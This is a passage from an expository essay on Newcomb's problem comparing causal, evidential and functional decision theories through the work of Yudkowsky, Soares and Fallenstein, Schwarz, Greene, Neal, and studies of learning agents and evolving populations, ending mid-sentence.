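A causal agent who cannot rewrite her algorithm may still be able to control her later choice by controlling what she will know when she makes it. Yudkowsky shows this with Bostrom's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor sometimes waits until the player has chosen before filling box B. Suppose it waits in 10% of cases and never makes a mistake.

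If the player does not know which case she is in, CDT tells her to take only box B. There is a 10% chance that her act will cause the predictor to put the million in the box, in which case taking one box gets her $999,000 more than taking both. There is a 90% chance that the contents are already settled, in which case it gets her $1,000 less. On average, taking one box is better by

0.1 × 999,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 99,000

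dollars. She takes one box and, since the predictor never errs, she gets $1,000,000 in both cases.

Now suppose that somebody is going to tell her the truth before she chooses. If she learns that the predictor is waiting, she will take one box and get $1,000,000. If she learns that it has already moved, she will take both boxes and get $1,000, because it will have foreseen this. Her average is then

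0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,900

dollars, so she would pay up to $899,100 not to know. True information that costs nothing should not harm someone who uses it well, because she can always ignore it. The causal agent foresees that she will not ignore it.

This price applies when she decides whether to be told before the predictor has had a chance to move. Suppose instead that a stranger offers her the information at 7:55am, after any early forecast has been made. She now treats the contents of a box filled early as fixed. In the 90% of cases where the predictor has moved, knowing this would let her take the extra $1,000, and in the other cases it would change nothing. She would therefore pay $900 at 7:55 to hear something she would have paid $899,100 at 6am to avoid hearing.

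Gloria would pay nothing at either time. Her decision-type determines what is in the box whether or not the predictor waits, so she takes only box B in both cases and the information makes no difference to her.

### The blind spot

If a causal agent reflects at 6am on how she makes decisions, she corrects this reversal, but she doesn't if she reflects after the forecast.

Suppose Reena first thinks about her algorithm at 7:30am, half an hour after an ordinary predictor examined her. By the usual causal reckoning, binding herself to take one box would now cost her $1,000 whatever box B holds, so she leaves her algorithm alone. She may know that players who change their algorithms at 7:30 nearly always find the million, because the predictor foresaw the change, and that the others nearly always find box B empty. But she treats this like the record of one-boxers, as good news about a box she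 cannot affect. She uses CDT to decide whether to keep CDT, so she again leaves out the link between her decision-type and the forecast.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with an agent called Abby, whose decision rule works properly except when she has exactly four options. In those cases she might, for example, pick the worst one, taking $10 when offered a choice of $10, $20, $30 or $40. When she considers whether to repair her rule, she has only two options, to repair it or leave it, so the rule works. She sees that the repair would make her better off and makes it. If a friend suggested three repairs, doing nothing would be a fourth option and she might choose badly, but she could avoid this by comparing the repairs two at a time.

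Abby's fault does not affect her judgement about the fault, but the causal agent's omission affects both her choice of boxes and her judgement about how to choose. If the omission is a mistake, the agent will not discover it by reflecting further at 7:30.

A causal theorist will deny that it is one. On her view, the agent at 7:30 sees no reason to change because there is none, just as she will see no reason to leave $1,000 behind at 8am. The agent's approval of her own algorithm cannot settle this, since the alphabetical chooser also approves of hers. The reversal over time is harder to explain away. The agent has the same goals, theory and knowledge of how the predictor works at 6am and at 7:30, yet she reaches different conclusions about what she should do at 8am. The causal theorist has to say that both conclusions are right, because the agent could affect different things at the two times.

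### What her change cannot reach

If Reena changes her algorithm only because of what the change will cause, she has no reason to change how she responds to forecasts that it cannot affect. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and draws the line precisely. Suppose that a causal agent gains the power to rewrite herself at 7am, that the predictor makes its forecast at 9am, and that she chooses afterwards. She wants her later self to act as follows:

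| When the predictor examined her | Can the 7am change affect what it found? | Her later self should take |
|---|---|---|
| 8am | Yes | Only box B |
| 6am | No | Both boxes |

In both rows the forecast comes two hours after the change, so the relevant difference is when the predictor got its information. The predictor can be just as accurate in the second row, because it can work out from what it learned at 6am that she will rewrite herself at 7am, and how. She uses the same algorithm in both cases but thinks she can influence only one of the forecasts. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma, she wants to cooperate with a copy of herself made after 7am and defect against one made before.

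Yudkowsky calls the resulting algorithm "Son-of-CDT". He thinks it follows a logical decision theory (his name for the family that includes TDT and FDT) for correlations that formed after 7am, and CDT for those that formed earlier. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the time of creation as having "magical significance" for the new agent. Any agents it creates inherit that same moment. dxu, a commenter on an essay by Carlsmith, concludes that a causal agent can't really fix itself, because it will keep neglecting the older correlations even if the predictor could foresee the change.

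A causal agent who wants money won't choose to become exactly like Gloria, even though an agent like Gloria would get more money from a predictor with old information. When she considers the change at 7am, she holds fixed whatever the predictor learned at 6am, and with it the probability that box B will be full. With that probability fixed, a later self who takes both boxes always gets $1,000 more than one who takes only box B. She therefore expects full conversion to cost her $1,000 in every such game, however rich the agents who have converted are.

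Whether Reena converts completely may depend on which rules she can choose. Suppose she must either keep CDT or adopt Gloria's rule for every problem. If every predictor is 90% accurate, Gloria's rule gains her $799,000 in each game where the predictor examines her after the change and, by her own reckoning, costs her $1,000 in each game where it examined her before. She adopts the rule unless she expects at least 799 games with an earlier examination for every game with a later one. If she can write any rule she likes, she adds an exception for predictions based on information from before the change. Her resolution to do whatever Gloria would do is therefore right by causal standards only if no old information matters, or if the exception is too much trouble to write.

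An evidential agent also has reason to bind herself, but her reason depends on what she has observed, whereas a causal agent's depends on when the predictor got its information. Before she sees inside a transparent box B, she would bind herself to take only that box, even if the predictor had already examined her, because doing so would be evidence that it contains the million. Once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so she takes both boxes.

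### Old source code

Soares and Fallenstein consider whether an artificial agent that starts with CDT could be left to improve its own decision procedure. They use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. The agent first has a chance to rewrite itself. Somebody then copies it, both copies have another chance to rewrite themselves, and they play each other.

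Before the copying, CDT recommends a change that will make both copies cooperate, which raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the agent doesn't make the change then, CDT recommends no change afterwards, because each copy now treats the other's behaviour as independent of its own. Both copies therefore defect. The agent's preferences stay the same, but CDT recommends pursuing them differently before and after the copying. An agent that foresees this will try to prevent it by committing its later self to the standard it uses now.

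Soares and Fallenstein argue that this is not good enough, even though an agent that rewrites itself on its first day will do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins later and cannot change the past. In a case they call Retro Blackmail, a researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code and can predict from it what the agent will do. She can release a virus that will cost the agent and herself $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and can still rewrite itself before she decides.

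The agent would do best to be one that makes itself refuse to pay, because the researcher would foresee this from the original code and leave the virus alone. But the agent's rewriting has no causal effect on the original code or what that code implies. If the researcher is going to release the virus, the agent is better off paying $100 million than losing $150 million, so by causal standards a commitment to refuse can only hurt it, and it declines to rewrite itself. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to stop someone else from making the change, since it thinks the change would cost it $50 million.

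Rewriting itself sooner would not help the agent, because its original code exists from its first moment and no change it makes can causally affect what a researcher could deduce from that code. Choosing a policy before looking at the evidence is not enough either. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a version of CDT that does this refuses ordinary blackmail, where it can commit itself before anyone has its code, but still pays in the retroactive case. To refuse in that case too, the agent must treat the researcher's prediction as depending on the output of its own algorithm, as FDT does.

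An agent can reduce the danger of Retro Blackmail by keeping its code secret, as a defender of CDT can point out, because the blackmailer needs both the old code and great skill at prediction. But the general problem can arise without source code. An old friend may predict what a woman will do from what she was like at school, and may foresee her adult resolutions too. If she resolves at forty, for purely causal reasons, to be trustworthy, the resolution covers people who form their opinion of her from then on. It gives her no reason to keep her word to a friend who trusted her because he foresaw, years ago, that she would become trustworthy.

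## Agents that learn or evolve instead of knowing the problem

Gloria at 8am and Reena at 6am both reason from an accurate account of how the predictor works. An animal or a simple learning program has no such account, but it may come to act as though it did, because the results of past choices affect what it or its descendants do next. Reward and reproduction can therefore link what a decision shapes to what shapes the decision, as knowledge does for Gloria.

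### How winnings can stand in for knowledge

Suppose that people in a large population inherit a tendency to take either one box or both, and have children in proportion to what they win from a predictor that is right 90% of the time. One-boxers then win almost nine times as much as two-boxers on average, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows by that factor each generation. If one-boxers start as 1% of the population, they make up 8% after one generation, 45% after two and 98% after four. One-boxing spreads even if nobody knows that a predictor exists, because a player's type affects what is in the box, the contents affect how many children the player has, and the children inherit the player's type.

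Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, study a game of this kind, in which predictors can observe each player's type. Players who take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utility take one box, while those who ignore it take both. Evolution favours the one-boxers, and this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. An inherited type, like Reena's 6am commitment, exists before the forecast and helps cause it, so a causal theorist should also expect one-boxers to multiply.

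Feedback is an imperfect substitute for knowledge, though. Gloria's knowledge influences the choice it concerns, while winnings can influence only later choices, so feedback doesn't help with a problem that arises only once. Gloria can also compare types that nobody has ever been, but selection and learning respond only to what somebody has tried. Feedback also reflects only the effects that change rewards or numbers of children. If taking one box harmed a stranger, Gloria would count the harm if she cared about it, but the harm would not slow the spread of one-boxers.

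Yudkowsky defines determinative symmetry in terms of what an agent believes her choice determines, so it does not describe this loop. Someone who has never heard of the predictor has no beliefs about the link, so she satisfies the condition trivially, whether she takes one box or both by instinct. A version for learners and populations would have to concern actual effects, requiring that any effect a type has on its bearers' payoffs help determine how common the type becomes. Whether that holds depends on what the feedback makes more common, which may be an act, a policy or a whole way of deciding.

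### An agent with nothing to learn

A May 2026 paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, includes a test on Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent does not always assign probabilities to its hypotheses. Where it has no basis for them, it rates each policy by the worst result that the hypotheses allow. The experimenters used small prizes:

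| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, then draws its act at random from that policy. The predictor reads the policy, not the act, and forecasts one box with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α),

where its accuracy α lies between 0.5 and 1. At α = 1 it forecasts one box exactly as often as the agent takes it, and at α = 0.5 it guesses at random. Combined with the payoff table, this gives each policy an average reward of

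11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

The reward rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below 0.55. This threshold is higher than the standard problem's 0.5005 because the small prize here is a tenth of the large one instead of a thousandth.

| Accuracy | Always one box | Always both | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | Both |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Any |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 | One box |
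| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | One box |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | One box |

The experimenters averaged their results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, taking both boxes below 0.55 and one box above it, and earned the matching reward.

This is unsurprising, because the experimenters gave the agent the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, which they acknowledge leaves "nothing to be learned". The agent does not revise its beliefs between episodes. Its worst-case reasoning makes no difference, because it has a single, fully specified hypothesis and so only one case to consider. It calculates the expected reward of each candidate policy and picks the one with the highest, much as Gloria compares lotteries. The experiment therefore confirms that a program can carry out Gloria's comparison, even when the options include random policies, but the agent's choice does not depend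 on feedback.

### Selection among ready-made agents

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations whose members follow different rules. In each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1% of them a new type at random, as a mutation.

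One of the games is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Half of the 3,000 agents start with FDT and half with CDT, and each plays 100 rounds per generation. Box A holds 1,000, a full box B holds 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents, like Fiona, take only box B when they see both boxes full, and they average 9,910 a round. CDT agents always take both and average 1,100. FDT agents quickly took over. When every agent started with CDT instead, mutation produced the first FDT agents, and after 200 generations the population looked the same as when half had started with FDT.

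Topper then drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, and FDT took over in three of six runs. The other three don't necessarily count against FDT, because when the predictor's accuracy is too low, FDT agents take both boxes too and neither group has an advantage. If box B can hold H and box A holds L, leaving box A behind wins more on average only when the accuracy is above H/(2H − L). This threshold is about 53% with the original prizes, but it approaches 100% as L approaches H.

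In a second game, the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. The defectors stand in for CDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they average 6.8, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they go on to dominate the population.

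When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. They began to take over at around 65%. When they started as a small minority, they won only if there was mutation. Without it, defectors kept outnumbering them about nine to one. According to Topper, FDT agents started cooperating only once they were roughly as common as defectors, so mutation had to bring them to that point before selection could favour them.

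In the third game, agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the closer they come to two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the expected average. The population settled at 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result depends a lot on how Topper programmed the CDT agents, each of which leaves all other CDT agents out of its estimate of the average. Topper concedes that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow.

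The FDT agents in all of these games started with their decision theory, the payoffs, the accuracy of the predictor or signal, and the assumption that others like them would choose alike. They worked out the best choice from this information, and their winnings determined how much they reproduced. An agent that left box A behind by reflex would have spread just as fast against the 99% predictor. The simulation illustrates that selection can favour the choices FDT recommends, but it does not show that random variation would produce an agent that reasons this way.

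### Learners that credit single acts

In their 2021 paper, Bell and colleagues study agents that are given far less information and aren't told the payoffs or how the predictor works. These agents are value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each act. They usually take the act with the highest estimate and sometimes try the others.

The central theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that the learner eventually almost always takes an act with the highest estimate. Any policy the learner converges to must then be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy.

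In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the learner's probability p of taking one box and puts 10 in box B with that probability. Box A always holds 5. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p.

The last line shows that the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Suppose a learner takes one box 90% of the time. It averages 9 in those rounds and 14 in the rounds when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor reads the new policy and fills box B less often. This lowers the average reward for each act by the same amount, so taking both still looks better by 5. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, and a learner that settles there earns 5 instead of 10.

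This learner has no theory of causation, but it leaves out the same thing as the causal agent. It compares two acts under the same policy, although the contents of the box vary with the policy. Its income falls as its habits change, but it keeps no estimate for policies, so it cannot connect the fall in income to the change in habits.

Exploring less can protect one-boxing. If a learner doesn't keep trying every act, its policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, which means that the acts it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act, including always taking one box, meets this condition. A learner that gave up on two boxes after a few unlucky rounds could keep the best policy because it never found out that two boxes would pay more.

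Bell and colleagues give an example with self-driving cars. Suppose a company runs a trial in which a car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, and other drivers cannot tell which days. The trial might show that caution prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if the cars are always cautious and people know it, other drivers may cut in front of them more often, which makes journeys longer still and cancels some of the safety benefit. The trial misses this response because it measures the effects of caution as an act, not as a policy, which is what the company needs to know.

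Some problems have several ratifiable policies of unequal value. In one coordination game, two players get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose the opponent draws its act from the learner's own policy. If the learner's policy is always to choose b, an occasional a earns nothing, so the learner has no reason to change, although always choosing a would earn twice as much.

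In other problems the ratifiable policy is the best one, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already picked a city by predicting his policy. The man does best to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. A learner that always gives most of its probability to one favourite act can never mix evenly, so it never settles. Learners that spread their choices more smoothly did find the best policy in a similar game, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues prove that even these learners almost surely never settle in a three-act game they constructed.

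### What gets the credit

Learning and evolution can each favour either answer to Newcomb's problem, depending on whether the feedback goes to the same thing that the predictor responds to.

| | What gets the credit | What the designers supplied | Result in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian agent | Policies, by calculation | Payoffs, accuracy and a model of the predictor | Best policy at every accuracy |
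| Topper's populations | Whole decision rules | The competing rules and the facts they use | FDT spreads if the predictor is accurate enough |
| Value-based learners | Single acts | A method of learning | Both boxes, if they keep exploring and settle |

A learner can avoid the third result by estimating the reward of each policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that learn this way converge to the best policy among those they consider. They question only how practical the method is, because there are far more policies than acts to evaluate.

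Crediting acts is enough if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Box B is then full in most of the rounds in which the agent takes one box, and the agent's estimates reflect this. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) finds that ordinary learning algorithms reach the choice with the highest expected utility in such a version of the problem. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent who repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems will act as EDT recommends.

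This raises the gum problem again, in which a person learns more from trying gum herself than from other people's records. Selection is like the records because it compares different people. Suppose that people inherit the taste for gum along with the gene, so that all carriers chew and nobody else does. By the second study's figures, 89% of chewers and 11% of abstainers would die early. Abstaining would spread, although each person would be safer if she chewed. Whether a type spreads depends on the effects of everything its bearers inherit with it, whereas Gloria knows the mechanism and can separate the effect of the gum from that of the gene.

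The outcome can also depend on how an agent responds to feedback. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent to see what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets 1 if its actual choice is the same and loses 1 if it is different. An agent that ignores rewards by nature always gets 1, so selection could favour such agents. A learner that notices this pattern and decides to ignore rewards while it holds may still lose 1, because if its past rewards had all been zero, it would have seen no pattern and might have chosen differently.

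## Whether a higher payoff shows a more rational choice

A causal theorist can grant that Gloria leaves Newcomb's problem richer, on average, than a causal agent, and still question whether this makes her choice more rational. Gibbard and Harper put the one-boxer's argument as the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Evidential and causal agents both want to be millionaires, but the evidential agents usually succeed and the causal ones usually fail, so it seems that the evidential agents must be making the rational choice.

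This argument needs a link between wealth and rationality, but people who end up better off haven't always chosen better. Yudkowsky concedes this about the gum problem, where people without the gene outlive carriers even though the carriers are right to chew. A one-boxer therefore has to show that the causal agent is poor because of how she chooses, not because of the circumstances she faces.

### Rachel and Irene

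Gibbard and Harper blamed the circumstances for rational people doing worse in Newcomb's problem, since a predictor can make people rich by rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky replied that Newcomb's predictor rewards only a decision. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that the predictor does not look for irrationality, and adds that a predictor that did would pose a very different problem. He takes Gibbard and Harper to mean only that the choice it rewards happens to be irrational. He thinks a causal theorist who believes this should accept that rational people do worse in Newcomb's problem, without blaming the predictor.

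James Joyce describes a causal theorist who does roughly that. In his version of the problem, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. On Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Rachel accepts and Irene refuses, as he foresaw. They therefore had different options:

| | Rachel (no deposit) | Irene (deposit) |
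|---|---|---|
| Accept the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Refuse it | $0 | $1,000,000 |

When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. Rachel knew this, so she had good reason to think that there was no deposit and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel can say yes without admitting that she chose badly. She would like to have Irene's options because either of them is worth more than either of her own, but she still thinks Irene should have accepted the $1,000.

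Yudkowsky finds this position coherent but thinks it misdescribes what Rachel envies. A gum carrier who envies a non-carrier wishes for a different gene. Rachel can keep her own genes, upbringing and theory of choice. She only needs to be someone who refuses, for any reason, and on Monday she is deciding whether to refuse. Rachel can answer that refusing on Monday would not cause a deposit the previous Friday. Her envy can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether she should treat the column she is in as a background fact or as something that depends on her decision-type.

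Yudkowsky claims only that a causal agent who faces such a problem wishes she were Gloria, and would have changed her algorithm beforehand if she could. He writes that he cannot claim to have shown that causal decision theory is "irrational". He allows an exception for people who value a way of thinking for its own sake, and reports that Isaac Asimov once said he would take only box A. Someone who values causal reasoning more than any sum of money has no reason to change, but her approval of her own theory is then trivial.

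Yudkowsky raises the stakes to make readers care less about seeming rational. A black hole is heading for Earth. Box A holds a device that has a 5% chance of deflecting it, and box B holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. A causal agent takes both boxes on humanity's behalf, while an onlooker begs him to take only box B. The agent agrees that changing his algorithm before the forecast would have been better, but says it is now too late. Yudkowsky suggests that the rational decision may be the one people make when they care more about the stakes than about being rational. The causal agent can reply that he cares only about the stakes. If the devices work independently, taking both boxes raises the chance of survival from 99% to 99.05% if box B is full, and from zero to 5% if it is empty.

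### A million in plain sight

Gibbard and Harper also devised a variant in which the player opens box B first and keeps whatever is inside. She then decides whether to take the $1,000 in box A as well. Of a million people tested, 10,000 found a million dollars in box B. Only 100 of these took the extra $1,000. The other 9,900 left it, explaining that they would not be millionaires if they were the sort of people who took it.

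Evidential and causal agents both take the $1,000, as they do when both boxes are transparent. But the people who become millionaires are nearly always those who would leave it. If the taunt about wealth is a good argument in the standard problem, it is also a good argument for leaving $1,000 that you can see and are free to take. Gibbard and Harper found this conclusion absurd and inferred that the argument must be flawed.

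Yudkowsky accepts both the argument and its conclusion. Anyone who could commit herself before the forecast would commit to leaving the $1,000, so he thinks that a theory its followers would still endorse on reflection has to recommend leaving it. He thinks this advice looks absurd because people judge it by the very theories being tested, or by their existing habits of choice. The results can't be what makes it look absurd, since people who leave the money are rich. Someone who rejects every new theory because its advice looks absurd under her old one can never change her mind. Yudkowsky thinks that intuitions about choice can improve, just as physics students learn to work with curved space even though Kant thought that space had to be flat.

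Both sides therefore accept that if one-boxers' wealth shows that they chose rationally, so does the wealth of people who leave the visible $1,000. Gibbard and Harper deny that wealth shows this in either case, and Yudkowsky accepts that it does in both, so the variant refutes neither position. The variant is most awkward for an evidential theorist who asks causal theorists "why aren't you rich?" in the standard problem. Greene observes that in a world where people face the visible version, evidential agents tend to end up as poor as causal agents, and someone who leaves the $1,000 can ask both the same question.

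The evidential agent also takes only box B while it is closed, although she knows that she would take both boxes whatever she saw inside. Greene cites a principle from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that forbids this: if you can tell that one option would seem best to you whatever the full facts were, you should choose it now. An agent can satisfy this principle by taking both boxes in both versions or one box in both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes Arif Ahmed's answer to a similar objection. Ahmed says that an agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, because only beforehand is her choice a sign of what is in the box.

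Gibbard and Harper's story also leaves open exactly what the predictor forecasts. Neal points out that someone who takes one box if she sees the million and both if she doesn't will make either forecast come true, so a predictor who cared only about accuracy could leave her box empty. She can count on the million only if the predictor asks what she would do on seeing it. The case for leaving the $1,000 is therefore clearest when she sees the million. Whether to leave it when the other box is empty depends on which question the predictor asked.

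### The blackmailer and the engineer

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* calls FDT's advice "insane" in several cases, including the visible million. Schwarz had refereed a paper on FDT by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he then published his report and his objections to the theory. In his starkest case, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already received one. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

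FDT's advice here depends on how rarely the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and a proportion s of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1 each and refusers lose s × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better only if s is below one in a million. If he approached one refuser in a thousand, refusers would lose $1,000 on average and FDT would recommend paying. Hardly anyone who follows the advice that Schwarz calls insane is therefore ruined, but Schwarz is asking what the rare refuser who is blackmailed should do.

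Schwarz then disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. If we compare agents in the same situation, causal agents do better, whether a blackmailer has already approached them, they see a full box or they see an empty one. This comparison holds fixed everything that led up to the choice. If we instead compare whole lives or populations, the agents' theories can affect which situations they get into, and selfish FDT agents often do better. Schwarz concedes this, but prefers to test theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He can't prove that this test is better either.

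The second comparison is the one an engineer would need to build an agent that gained as much as possible over its lifetime. Schwarz doubts that she would always choose FDT, partly because she could change what the agent wants instead. A causal agent with enough pride would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit, so blackmailers would leave him alone. A causal agent who cared about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz's engineer would leave Newcomb's problem unsolved because it practically never arises. But changing what an agent wants also changes what counts as success for it, and Yudkowsky compares agents by a single set of goals. An engineer who wanted an agent to care only about money could not also give it pride.

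In Schwarz's strangest case, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably would not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A commenter objected that a line of such fathers could never have begun, because the first would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he meant the father's choice to match the son's probably, not certainly, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Gloria would not follow FDT here, because she compares what happens to people who choose differently, and her father's choice is the same whichever choice she makes.

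Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem. Schwarz doubts that they can define fairness without assuming what they want to prove. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because its outcome depends partly on what is in box B, which the player can't control. Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem is precise, but treating those problems, rather than action-determined ones, as the proper test of rationality takes a side in this dispute.

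### Theories as treatments

Greene defends the kind of comparison that Schwarz distrusts. He likens a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who varies a treatment, controls for everything else and records how patients do. The decision theorist's trials are thought experiments, and she measures how well agents bring about what they value. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary in these trials.

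| What the trial varies | What it holds fixed | Closed box B | Visible contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act does not cause, including the forecast | Both | Both |
| The act, as evidence | Only what the act is no evidence about | One box | Both |
| The decision theory | Whatever the theory does not cause | One box | One box |

In the third trial, each player adopts a theory before the predictor examines her, so the theory helps to cause the forecast. This lets Greene recommend taking one box using only causal notions. He also avoids the evidential agent's trouble with medical cases, because neither a person's choice nor her theory affects whether she has the gene. He can tell her to chew the gum without appealing to intuition.

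A trial must also specify how the player's beliefs relate to the actual chances. Nozick wrote only that the player has enormous confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine what anyone actually wins. Greene therefore imagines a world whose chances match the player's beliefs, gives her unlimited time to think, and compares average results. Like Yudkowsky, he excludes cases in which the rewards depend on the theory itself, just as a trial of a flu drug would not show that the drug fails if someone poisoned the patients who took it.

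Greene varies theories instead of acts because Greene thinks rationality should help people reach their goals. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all hold someone back, and it would be odd if rationality did too. Once a trial has removed the other obstacles, the agents who do best should be the most rational. Rachel would say that her obstacle was the psychologist's response to her rationality. Greene's principle sounds plausible, but Rachel has no reason to accept it if she thinks being rational means choosing the best act available.

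Greene's trials do not support all of Gloria's choices. If the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, her decision theory could not have influenced it. A trial would then test whatever produced her, which Greene says would not be a study of her rationality. Gloria takes one box even then, because she needs the forecast to depend on her decision-type and does not care whether her theory caused it. Greene's support for her, like Reena's resolution, therefore does not extend to predictions based on information that the agent could not affect. He mentions FDT as a possible way to overcome this limit. He also suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate trial, and the two-button problem supports this.

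Christopher Meacham's earlier proposal shows how hard it is to remove the limit while still reasoning causally. Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have chosen with her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. Greene points out that such an agent would not know whether the forecast had happened yet. If the forecast is never wrong, committing to take one box gains her $999,000 if she commits before the forecast and loses her $1,000 if she commits after it. She should commit only if the probability that the forecast has not happened yet is above 0.001, and it is hard to say what that probability would be for someone without any evidence.

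### How the predictor does it

Whether wealth is evidence that a choice was rational may also depend on how the predictor works. Neal, a statistician, argues that a moderately accurate predictor needs only ordinary statistics. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. That is easily accurate enough for an evidential agent to take one box, as long as she does not know too much about the method.

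Neal would take both boxes. The forecast matches the choice because the same schooling, religion or books influenced the player and the people who supplied the statistics. If she knew these common causes, she should take both boxes whatever they were, so he thinks her ignorance of them should make no difference. Yudkowsky's classification mostly supports him, because this predictor responds to the player's group, as a gene test would, and players who choose alike may face different lotteries. An FDT agent might disagree if she thought many of the people in the statistics had reasoned exactly as she does.

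To make his view more persuasive, Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor fills everybody's box B if most people in Toronto would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. The player knows that 80% of Torontonians would choose alike, but not which choice. If she considers herself typical, she thinks it 80% likely that most people would choose as she does. An evidential agent therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But every player finds the same thing in box B, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and nobody can criticize them for ending up poorer.

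Neal compares individuals within one city while holding the majority's choice fixed. If we compare cities instead, everyone who plays in a one-boxing city gets at least $1,000,000, and nobody in a two-boxing city gets more than $1,000. Gloria takes both boxes because one player's decision-type does not change the majority. An FDT agent who believed that most of the city ran the same computation as she does would take one box. As in the problem with the simulated TDT agent, they disagree because Gloria imagines a different player, while the FDT agent imagines her computation having a different output.

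Neal suspects that uncertainty draws people towards one box. He discusses an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky, who told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices, though no such program existed. About 65% took only one box, for stakes of around a dollar. In prisoner's dilemmas, Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate when they don't know what the other player did, even though they would defect if they knew the other player had cooperated and also if they knew the other player had defected. Each side can thus explain away the other's intuition. Yudkowsky thinks leaving money behind seems absurd because of our evolved habits of choice, while Neal attributes the appeal of one box to confusion about hidden causes.

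Neal's answer changes if the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that accuracy of 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts, and that such a simulation would be conscious. The player then cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. With an even chance of each, taking one box is better by

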